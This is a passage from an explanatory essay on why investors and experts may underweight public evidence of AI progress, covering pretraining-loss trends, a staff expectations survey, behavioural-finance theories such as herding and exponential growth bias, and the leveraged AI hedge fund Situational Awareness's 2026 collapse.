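| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences between the models' scores look small, and nobody outside OpenAI could have guessed from them which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this wasn't clear to the company in advance either. An investor who didn't know the earlier models' scores would have had little use for a leaked figure of 0.76.

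The trend is more informative. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

There are some doubts about the factor of seven. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict. An uncorrected switch would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look larger, but it could not by itself produce a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries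 that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and the test sample is small.

Much of the acceleration may not have been a secret before November. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described Spud, a model from around March, as two years of research coming together. People in the industry also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during the previous two years. A company that fixes such a problem should improve suddenly as it applies its backlog of ideas. OpenAI similarly credits the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation.

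But outsiders who relied on test scores would have missed it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note from 5 December about why two capability indexes show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. A model can be much better at predicting text but make poorer use of a long chain of reasoning, so its test scores rise by less.

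For most of 2026, OpenAI's staff had a precise measurement of something that outsiders could only infer from an executive's remarks. The consequences became visible later, when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, about seven months after the break in the trend. The published chart also includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders now know a little about what is coming next.

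Other companies have revealed less. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on the same test, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Mowshowitz suggests that legal limits on what it can say after going public may prevent it from doing so until they expire on 14 December.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

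If insiders know important things that the public does not, their beliefs should differ in particular ways. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, published the results in October. The table adds some figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*:

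| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| It will be able to by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| It will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |

The two groups agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about its future. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained this disagreement, the groups should also disagree about what AI can do today. That is a good argument against one kind of private information, experience with an exceptionally capable model that only the staff had used.

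It works less well against private knowledge of trends. If two people agree that a car is one kilometre away but only one can see its speedometer, they will disagree about when it arrives. Anthropic's staff often try unreleased models, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), and they can watch each one improve on the last. They also see how much of the work AI is doing. The median employee thought that AI already did 51% of the work needed to build a leading model and would do 80% by the end of 2027.

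People without any of this access can also have very high expectations. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the US growth in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.4% for the public, 17.1% for the staff, and 12.5% for 23,075 people who chose to answer a shorter version on Anthropic's website. The website visitors' median was about 60% of the way from the public's to the staff's, though few of them can have seen an unreleased model. They were interested enough in AI to seek out the quiz, which suggests that selection accounts for a good part of the gap between the public and the staff.

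Selection should be even stronger among the staff, since people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work at Anthropic. The staff may have held these views before they saw anything confidential. Experience with AI could also raise people's expectations. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected it to master at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among the staff, 96% expected this. But people who expect more from AI are probably also more willing to try it, so these figures do not show that using it changes anyone's mind.

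Staff also have a financial interest in optimism. Their pay includes awards tied to the company's stock, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*. This probably made optimism easier to believe, since their work and savings depend on the company. They are less likely to have been trying to talk up the shares, because the poll was internal and took place months before the flotation. Some employees also hold views that would not help promote the company. Tao Lin, a safety researcher there, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 and wants companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its present pace.

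The survey's design cannot explain much of the difference. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) excludes those answers. Counting them as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

Public news may have narrowed the gap slightly. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when the polling company repeated the questions between 17 and 24 September, the share of Americans expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points to 44%. That change is too large to be sampling error alone in surveys of this size. OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes result about ten days earlier, but the survey did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

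Differences in how people interpreted public evidence probably explain more of the gap than private information does, mainly because the website visitors came so close to the staff without inside access. A better test would be to ask new employees the same questions on their first day and again six months later. If their answers hardly changed after they had seen the unreleased models, private information could explain little of the gap.

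## Why might investors and experts neglect public evidence?

The people who took Anthropic's quiz had much the same public evidence as other Americans but drew different conclusions from it. Economists and psychologists have several explanations for why people might give public evidence too little weight, and these lead to different predictions. For example, if a price is wrong because few investors have read the news, it should jump when a newspaper puts the story on its front page, but if fund managers are afraid for their jobs, the price may stay wrong even after everyone has read the story.

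### Old news on a front page

On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. EntreMed was developing two drugs that cut off tumours' blood supply, and the drugs had made large tumours in mice disappear. Its shares closed at about $12 on Friday, opened at $85 on Monday and closed that day near $52. Strickland reported that 23.5 million shares changed hands on Monday, although only 12.3 million existed.

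Lev and Zhu point out that *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had already published the findings. EntreMed's finance chief said the article had simply made more people aware of the research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made the case famous among economists in a 2001 paper.

Investors had reacted somewhat to the original news. The shares rose 28% to $15.25 in November 1997, when *Nature* published one of the studies, but they had lost that gain by the following May. After the front-page article, the shares stayed around $30 for three weeks. The same findings had therefore added about $40 million to the company's value in November and more than $200 million in May.

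The case is good evidence that attention can move a price without new information, but weaker evidence that the earlier price was too low. The later price may have been too high. One analyst who recommended the shares had a target of $22, and neither drug became a cure for cancer. An index of biotechnology shares also rose 7.5% on the Monday, although one company's old results gave investors little new information about the whole industry.

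The closest AI parallel is DeepSeek's low training cost, which had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. Lev and Zhu argue that prices now reflect news by the time it reaches a newspaper, but the DeepSeek case suggests that this isn't always true. Still, limited attention is a poor explanation for errors that last for years. Analysts kept underestimating Nvidia's sales even though AI has been on front pages since 2023.

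### Change that is predictable but far away

Investors might also pay little attention to anything more than a few years away. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) tested this with births, which allow unusually reliable long-range forecasts. If many children are born in 2004, demand for school buses will rise in about 2010. Investors who look far enough ahead will buy shares in bus makers in 2004, but those who look only five years ahead will wait until 2005, and anyone who has read the birth statistics could predict the resulting rise in share prices.

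DellaVigna and Pollet studied 48 American industries, from toys and bicycles to nursing homes. They forecast how many people of each age there would be, using only information available at the time. They used old household surveys to estimate how much people of each age spend on each product, and combined the two into a forecast of demand. Their analysis of stock returns between 1974 and 2003 concentrated on the 20 industries most sensitive to age.

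Demand growth in the next five years did not reliably predict share returns, which suggests that investors had already taken account of it, but growth five to ten years ahead did predict them. When this later growth was one percentage point a year higher, the industry's shares returned an extra 5 to 10 percentage points over the next year, after adjusting for the whole market. A portfolio that bought the industries with the best long-range prospects and bet against those with the worst earned about 6% a year more than standard risk models would predict.

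These results are less solid than they look. Birth rates change slowly, so 30 years of data contain only a few independent events, such as the baby boom and the fall in births that followed. The effect was only marginally significant when DellaVigna and Pollet allowed for differences between years. Over the longer period from 1939, the portfolio's extra return was 4%, which was not statistically significant. They also could not rule out that an unmeasured risk explained the results.

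Still, a limit of about five years matches the forecasts analysts published. In 1990, 96% of the companies in a large database had at least one earnings forecast for two years ahead, but fewer than 10% had one for five years ahead.

Such a limit could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a company earns $1 billion this year and pays out all its profits. Those profits will grow by 30% a year for ten years and by 3% a year after that. If investors require a 10% return, the company's shares are worth about $106 billion. Investors who foresee only five years of fast growth, and assume 3% afterwards, will pay about $42 billion. Each year they foresee one more year of fast growth, so the shares return about 33% a year for five years, until the price reflects all the fast growth that remains.

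Analysts' forecasts that spending on data centres will almost stop growing after 2027 look like this kind of short-sightedness. But a benchmark trend may stop, so it is a much weaker basis for a forecast than births that have already happened. The theory also doesn't explain the errors in forecasts of Nvidia's sales a year ahead, because a year is well within the period that DellaVigna and Pollet think investors examine carefully.

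### News that spreads from group to group

Public evidence of AI progress usually reaches AI researchers first, then technology investors, then everyone else. *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) models how prices move when news spreads gradually. Some investors in the model, called "newswatchers", study a company's prospects. Each sees only part of the news at first and doesn't use the share price to infer what the others know. If news that justifies an $8 rise takes four weeks to reach all the newswatchers, the price rises by $2 a week.

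The other investors, "momentum traders", ignore the news and buy shares that have been rising. They shorten the delay, but they can't tell whether a rise came from news or from earlier momentum traders, so they go on buying for too long. As a rough illustration, suppose their buying adds half of the previous week's rise:

| Week | Total rise with newswatchers only | Total rise with momentum traders too |
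|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $4 | $5 |
| 3 | $6 | $8.50 |
| 4 | $8 | $12.25 |

The price passes its correct level in the third week and has to fall later, so momentum traders who buy early make money and those who buy late lose it. If AI shares behave like this, someone who correctly believes that investors were slow to notice AI in 2023 can still lose money by buying in 2026.

There is some evidence that information about AI spreads slowly, but the delays are days rather than years. Machine-learning specialists noticed DeepSeek's R1 about a week before the wider public, and the shares most exposed to AI took about a week to finish reacting to major releases. Hong and Stein's basic model also concerns private information, so applying it to public news means assuming that people need some private expertise to interpret the news. That is plausible for a benchmark chart. The model also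 assumes that the investors who trade on this information, called newswatchers, learn nothing from prices, which is harder to believe of professionals. Hong and Stein acknowledge that if newswatchers did learn from prices, the delay could disappear.

Investors may also be slow to abandon an old theory. *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts* (Hong, Stein and Yu, 2007) models investors who use one simple theory at a time and replace it only after it has forecast badly for a while. For example, an analyst who thinks of chipmaking as a cyclical business might treat Nvidia's first excellent year as the peak, make the same mistake the next year, and then suddenly change their mind. This would produce several errors in the same direction, as in the forecasts of cloud companies' spending, although those errors could have other causes.

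### Repeated doubling

People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, a mistake called **exponential growth bias**. In the 1970s, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 Dutch psychology students series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). The students had 20 seconds to say how high each series would go if nothing stopped it. Each number in this example is about 2.7 times the one before, and Wagenaar and Timmers put the correct answer at about 8,100. The line they fitted to the students' answers implies a typical guess of about 440.

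More data made the guesses worse. Students who saw only 3, 20 and 148 typically guessed about 780, while those who saw seven points on the same curve guessed about 320. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. If they are right, someone who follows every AI release might forecast less progress than someone who checks once a year.

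The way people describe the growth matters too. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all Swiss university students, about a disease with 974 cases. They told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and the other that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the number of cases would be

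974 × 2^10 = 974 × 1,024 ≈ 1 million

The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day would give about 8,600, so the typical person in the first group hardly allowed for compounding. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that more than 80% of each group thought most other people's answers were too low, yet 90% of the first group and 67% of the second gave answers that were too low themselves.

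AI forecasters have some protection from this bias. METR reports doubling times, and people often plot its results on a logarithmic scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that logarithmic scales and mathematical knowledge reduced the error. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes slips in arithmetic from a general misunderstanding of exponential growth, and the spreadsheets financial analysts use can correct only the arithmetic. Todd, who knew the mathematics, still blamed some of his low forecasts on misreading progress on a logarithmic scale.

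Apart from such admissions, it is hard to show that this bias lowered AI forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue, but AI forecasters cannot know that it will. A commenter on the forum post *all exponentials are eventually s curves* argues that a growth model is inadequate if it leaves out when the growth will end. The LEAP experts who expected time horizons to grow much more slowly after 2026 may have underestimated repeated doubling, or they may have deliberately forecast a slowdown.

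### The cost of being wrong alone

A fund manager can notice the evidence and interpret it correctly but still follow other managers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy others' decisions and ignore their own information. Employers can't observe skill directly, so they tend to blame bad luck when every manager loses money on the same investment, but are likely to blame a manager who loses money alone.

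Here is a made-up example of how an investment's outcome affects a manager's career:

| | Manager is right | Manager is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the crowd | +1 | −2 |
| Goes against the crowd | +3 | −10 |

If the manager thinks the crowd is wrong with probability p, going against it is worthwhile when

3p − 10(1 − p) > (1 − p) − 2p

This requires p to be above 11/16, or about 69%. A manager who is 60% sure that the market has underestimated AI will therefore invest as if it has not. If most managers reason this way, the price can stay wrong even though most of them privately think it is wrong.

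Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers herd only if good managers tend to receive similar information, so that agreeing with others looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that even in Scharfstein and Stein's model, herding requires this assumption only in special cases. Herding may therefore be more common than the original theory implied.

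Evidence also suggests that bold forecasts are risky for analysts. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate.

Herding could explain why analysts raised their forecasts for Nvidia together after the company issued guidance, since the guidance let them all move without standing out. But they would also have moved together if they had all sensibly used the same new information. A bold forecast may also be less risky for an analyst's career when it is high. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts had better careers than others who were equally accurate, and that optimism mattered more when their own firm had underwritten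 the shares. Brokerages' incentives should therefore have pushed forecasts for Nvidia up. Herding in AI forecasts is still inferred from how analysts behave elsewhere.

Traders who have to show profits quickly have another reason to follow one another. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that traders who will sell before a company's long-run value becomes clear may all study the same facts, even facts that have nothing to do with that value. This is because they profit from information only if others soon act on it too. In AI, this could lead traders to study Nvidia's next quarterly forecast closely and ignore a chart of model performance that they expect other traders to ignore.

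### Distrust of people who profit from the claim

Discounting AI companies' statements about their own progress is sensible, but it is easy to discount them too much.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is close to a major advance, and that the company would claim to be close 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The company's claim should then raise the investor's estimate only to 14%. If an outside evaluator would make the same claim 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the evaluator's claim should raise the estimate from 10% to 50%.

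There is direct evidence of this mechanism in AI. The head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, but many of the LEAP panellists who gave low odds of AI solving one ignored or distrusted his statement. If the theory is right, people should also respond more to METR than to the companies it evaluates, as many did in November 2026. But distrust is a poor reason to ignore a released model that anyone can test, or revenue in audited accounts.

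### The comparison with early 2020

Some writers on AI compare the present with January and February 2020, when the evidence about COVID-19 was public but most people carried on as normal. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 index of American shares still reached a record high on 19 February. By 23 March it had fallen by about a third.

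The high share prices of mid-February were consistent with a reasonable estimate of the risk, even though investors seemed to be ignoring an exponential trend that had been public for a month. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related disease, in 2003. If investors saw a 10% chance of a pandemic that would reduce share prices by a third, the expected loss would have lowered prices by only about 3%. Raising that chance to 50% when outbreaks appeared in Italy, Iran and South Korea would have caused a further fall of about 14%. Prices actually fell by a little over 11% in the last week of February.

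There is good evidence that ordinary people misjudged how quickly the coronavirus was spreading, but it doesn't show that investors did. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports an experiment in which participants estimated the number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. On average, they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. The S&P 500 had already lost at least a quarter of its value by then, so the public's bias did not stop share prices from falling.

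The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. Coronavirus cases could double in days, so anyone who doubted the trend soon learned whether they were wrong. Doubts about transformative AI can last for years. The virus was also clearly bad for most companies, but economists disagree about whether transformative AI should raise or lower share prices and interest rates.

Even people who correctly predicted the pandemic could misjudge its effect on shares. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020, while the virus was still spreading, because governments and central banks had spent heavily to support the economy. Someone who recognises transformative AI early will also have to guess how governments will respond.

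### Which mistakes can survive among professionals?

In a market, a few well-funded investors can correct a mistake that most people make, unless obstacles that economists call limits to arbitrage stop them. Surveys lack this correction because careless answers count as much as careful ones.

| Mechanism | Evidence in AI cases | Could it keep prices wrong among professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | DeepSeek's training cost | For days or weeks, probably not for years |
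| Neglect of the distant future | Indirect, from long-range spending forecasts | Yes, if few investors can wait for the profit |
| Slow diffusion | Share prices after model releases | Yes, but the AI evidence covers only days |
| Exponential growth bias | Todd's account of his own errors | Probably not, since a few numerate traders could correct it |
| Reputational herding | None that clearly separates it from shared information | Yes, because it comes from how employers judge professionals |
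| Distrust of interested sources | LEAP panellists' explanations | Yes, until someone independent checks the claim |

Exponential growth bias therefore explains survey answers better than it explains prices. AI researchers who answer a long questionnaire gain nothing from calculating carefully, and many seem to have picked a delay that sounded reasonable. High pay, by contrast, does not remove reputational herding and may make it worse, since a well-paid manager has more to lose by being fired.

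Neither mechanism easily explains the superforecasters' low forecasts in the 2022 tournament, since they had no clients to lose and had months to check their reasoning. A simpler explanation is that they expected rapid progress to fade. Analysts who remembered earlier slumps in the chip industry had a similar reason to keep their forecasts low, whatever their employers rewarded.

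## Can investors profit from recognising AI progress early?

Anyone who thinks that investors neglect public evidence of AI progress can bet on that view by buying AI shares. If those shares were underpriced, people who bought early should have earned more than a fair reward for the risk. Some of them became very rich. But underpriced shares can fall further before they recover. The best-known fund built on AI trends nearly collapsed in July 2026, while AI progress was speeding up.

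### Nvidia's shares before and after ChatGPT

When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, a share in Nvidia cost about $9. (This and the other early prices are adjusted for later share splits.) On 4 December 2026 it closed at $138.81, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 4* (2026). An investor who read the paper, bought shares and held them would have made about 15 times their money, or roughly 52% a year.

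Holding the shares would have been hard. They reached about $33 in November 2021 and then fell by two thirds, to about $11 in October 2022. By then the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been public for more than two years, and ChatGPT would be released less than two months later. Investors were worried about rising interest rates, weak sales of gaming chips and new American limits on exports to China. None of these worries was evidence against the scaling laws, but investors who believed in them still lost money. Someone who bought at the peak and borrowed half the money would have lost all of their own money by July 2022.

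Some prominent investors sold Nvidia shares before the rise. SoftBank sold a stake of nearly 5% in January 2019 for about $3.6 billion, and those shares would now be worth about 40 times as much. OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until a year later, so SoftBank can hardly have ignored them. ARK Innovation, the flagship fund of the investor Cathie Wood, sold the last of its Nvidia shares in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Wood was very optimistic about AI but thought Nvidia was too expensive, so the fund missed most of the gain.

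Nvidia's rise does not prove that its price in 2022 was a mistake. Suppose investors wanted a return of 10% a year and saw a 10% chance that the shares would be worth $110 in four years and a 90% chance that they would be worth $5.70. A fair price would have been

(0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $5.70) / 1.1^4 = $11

which is what they cost in October 2022. If the unlikely outcome then happens, the price rises tenfold and investors look foolish, even though they had the odds right. One share cannot show whether they did.

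An investor convinced by GPT-3 might have backed Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, instead of Nvidia. Graphcore was worth about $2.8 billion in 2020, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

### How a correct investor can be ruined

Even someone who has spotted a real mistake in a price may fail to profit from it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage*. Skilled traders mostly invest other people's money. Their clients can't tell directly whether a trader is right, so they look at recent results and withdraw money after losses. In the model, a fund starts with F1 and puts D1 of it into an underpriced share at price p1. When the price moves to p2, the fund has

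F2 = F1 − a × D1 × (1 − p2/p1)

If *a* is 1, the fund simply bears its loss. If *a* is higher, clients also take money out.

Suppose a share is worth $100 but costs $80. A fund invests all of its $100 million in it, and the price falls by a quarter, to $60. If *a* is 1, the fund has $75 million left. If *a* is 3, investors also withdraw $50 million, which leaves $25 million and forces the fund to sell two thirds of its holding. The sale pushes the price down further, even though the share now offers a gain of 67% instead of 25%. Skilled traders may therefore be least able to correct prices when prices are most wrong. Those who foresee this will bet less from the start, so the mispricing can last.

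An investor who borrows also depends on lenders, who are usually less patient than clients. An investor who holds L dollars of shares for each dollar of their own loses everything if prices fall by 1/L, which is 25% at four times leverage. Much smaller falls also cause problems because they raise leverage. If the investor has $100 of capital and $400 of shares, a 10% fall leaves $360 of shares and $60 of capital, which is six times leverage. To return to four times, the investor has to sell $120 of shares, a third of what is left, at the lower price.

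### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner started his fund, Situational Awareness, in late 2024 with Carl Shulman, who had argued that short AI timelines offered profitable bets. They bought shares in companies that AI would need as it grew, such as memory chip makers and data centre owners, as well as private shares in Anthropic. They also sold software companies short, betting that their shares would fall. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) puts the starting capital at about $225 million. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile account that draws on the fund's November 2026 letter to investors, puts it at a little over $100 million.

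The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 gained 6%, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* (2025). The German article gives a return of 193% for the whole year. That is consistent with a report cited in The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026) that the fund had gained 1,000% since its launch and 270% in the first five months of 2026. Those two figures imply a gain of about 197% before 2026 (11 / 3.7 = 2.97).

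This table shows what happened to $100 invested at the start of 2025, after fees:

| Date | Reported return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | +47% in six months | $147 |
| End of 2025 | +193% for the year | $293 |
| End of May 2026 | +270% since January | $1,084 |
| End of June 2026 | +439% since January | $1,579 |
| End of July 2026 | −67% in the month | $521 |
| End of September 2026 | −65% for the quarter | $553 |

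In July, investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off. Several of the fund's disclosed holdings, including Sandisk, Nebius and CoreWeave, fell by more than 35% during the month, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. On 24 July Aschenbrenner was still inviting clients to add money by 1 August.

*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that banks then demanded more collateral, so he sold shares, which pushed prices down further. It adds that rival traders worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell more. In a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026), he compared this to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

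Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund company, Citadel, bought most of the listed shares held by the fund Situational Awareness for over 10% less than their market value. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* puts the sale at about $16 billion, so the discount alone cost the fund roughly $1.6 billion. Some of the shares then rose by 20% or more the same day.

Citadel's flagship fund had gained only 0.45% in 2026 before the last week of July, but it finished the month up 5.9%, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff*. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, traders who still have money can make this kind of profit when others must sell. Citadel was nearly forced to sell in 2008, when its two largest funds lost about half their value. Newsday attributes their survival largely to rules that kept clients from withdrawing their money.

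Situational Awareness kept its Anthropic shares and recovered slightly in August and September. A 439% gain followed by a 65% loss gives

5.39 × 0.35 = 1.8865

or a gain of 88.65% for the year to September. The fund reported 88.5%, and rounding explains the difference. But only people who had invested by January earned this. Someone who joined at the end of May would have had 5.39 / 3.70 × 0.35 = 0.51 of their money left, a loss of about half.

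### How much had the fund borrowed?

Reports differ on the fund's leverage. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, while according to the German article it held about four dollars of shares per dollar of capital. Mint reported that the fund entered July with bets on rising shares worth 1.6 times its capital and bets on falling shares equal to its capital.

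Leverage of four at the start of July is hard to reconcile with the result. In his July letter, described in Financial Express' *Very expensive scars*, Aschenbrenner wrote that several core holdings had fallen by half or more. At four times leverage, even a 35% fall would have cost 140% of the fund's capital, unless hedges or early sales had saved it. The figures in Mint fit better. If the shares it owned fell by 40% and those it had bet against rose by 3%, the loss would be

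1.6 × 40% + 1 × 3% = 67%

Both accounts could be correct if they describe different dates. Suppose the fund had $100 of capital, $160 of shares and $100 of short positions in other shares. If the shares it owned fell by 30% and the others did not move, its capital would fall to $52 and its shares to $112, while its short positions would stay at $100. Its total positions would rise from 2.6 to 4.1 times its capital without any new borrowing. The Anthropic stake made it harder to repay the banks because the fund could not sell it quickly. The fund tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake that week, but the deal fell through.

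### The October sell-off and Anthropic's debut

The fund then stopped borrowing but kept betting on AI. In September it spent about $315 million on call options, which gain value if shares rise far enough. The fund could not lose more on these options than it paid for them.

AI shares fell again in October. National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns* reports that an index of chip shares lost more than 15% that month. Demand for computing remained strong, but investors worried about the cost of data centres and the debt needed to build them. SharonAI, the fund's largest disclosed shareholding, lost 58% in October, and Iren lost 41%. NDTV Profit (2026) notes that the fund's filing shows only its holdings at the end of September, so it may have sold some of these shares during October.

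It could have survived even if it kept them all. Its disclosed shares were worth about $530 million at the end of September. If these and the options had become worthless, it would have lost about $850 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $10 billion it had left after July. This is not an estimate of its actual result, because the filing leaves out its private and foreign holdings.

According to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), chip shares fell by 12% on 5 November, even though METR reported faster progress at Anthropic that day. Investors had other worries that week, including how the midterm elections would affect data centres.

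Nvidia's shares nearly halved, from a record close of $239.24 on 6 October to $125.53 on 20 November. AI explains only part of the fall, because Jensen Huang also resigned as chief executive on 11 November. The shares rose 31% in a day when the board reinstated him, IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026) reports. They fell again on 4 December, to about their price at Christmas 2024, which Barchart's *If You Were Gifted $10,000 of Nvidia Stock Last Christmas* (2025) puts at around $140. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than tripled between those two dates, but someone who foresaw that growth and held the shares throughout would have made almost nothing.

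Anthropic's flotation gave most investors their first chance to buy shares in a company devoted to developing leading AI models. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Trading began on 19 November:

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
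| 19 November, close | About $97 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

An investor who bought at the opening price without borrowing was 9% ahead by 3 December. With four times leverage, the same investor would have lost everything within a week, when the price fell below $83.63.

Some of what moves Anthropic's share price has little to do with AI. On 15 December, existing shareholders may become free to sell up to 303 million shares, according to IBTimes UK. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 index will have to buy more than $12 billion of the shares when Anthropic joins it on 21 December.

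### Thesis, timing, shares and borrowing

Aschenbrenner's main thesis, that AI would require an enormous expansion of chips, data centres and power, has held up well. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that the expansion was under way even as the fund sold its shares. His bet against software companies did worse, as some of those shares rose by as much as 50% in July, when the fund most needed them to fall.

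He started the fund at a good time, but his timing was terrible when it was at its largest. According to Freedom Bunker, the fund began 2026 with a little over $4 billion and had grown almost tenfold by the end of June, mostly through investment gains. A 67% loss on $40 billion is about $27 billion, several times the fund's total earnings before 2026.

The choice of shares explains much of the gains and losses. The table compares the fund with other technology investors and two simple holdings without borrowing. The Nasdaq-100 returns to July and September are calculated from the monthly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq-100 On Track For First Monthly Loss Since July* (2026). Nvidia's return is from Mint's *Nvidia on fire again after massive $1 trn wipe out recently* (2026).

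| Investment | July 2026 | January to July | January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | −67% | +80% | +88.5% |
| Whale Rock's technology fund | −21.7% | +35.1% | Not available |
| Altimeter's AI-focused fund | −11% | +34% | Not available |
| Nasdaq-100 index | −6.6% | About +12% | About +20% |
| Nvidia | Not available | Not available | About +25% (to 2 October) |

From the start of 2025 to September 2026, the fund made about 5.5 times its investors' money, while Nvidia's shares rose by about two thirds. Simply holding shares in SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker, would have been more profitable than holding Nvidia. Freedom Bunker reports that the fund bought SK Hynix shares at around 180,000 won, and that they reached 2.9 million won before losing almost two thirds of their value. Anyone who bought at the fund's purchase price without borrowing and held on would still have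 had between five and six times their money in November. This roughly matches the fund's return to September, although few people could have picked SK Hynix in advance.

Aschenbrenner wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so he thinks even a well-built version of the fund would have lost at least half its value. Building it badly would then account for the remaining 17 percentage points or so of July's loss, about $7 billion. That split is generous to him, since a fund without any borrowing could have held the same shares through July and sold nothing.

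Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, summed up the mistake for The Free Press as "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the leverage at which wealth grows fastest in the long run. As an approximation,

growth above the interest rate = L × μ − L² × σ² / 2

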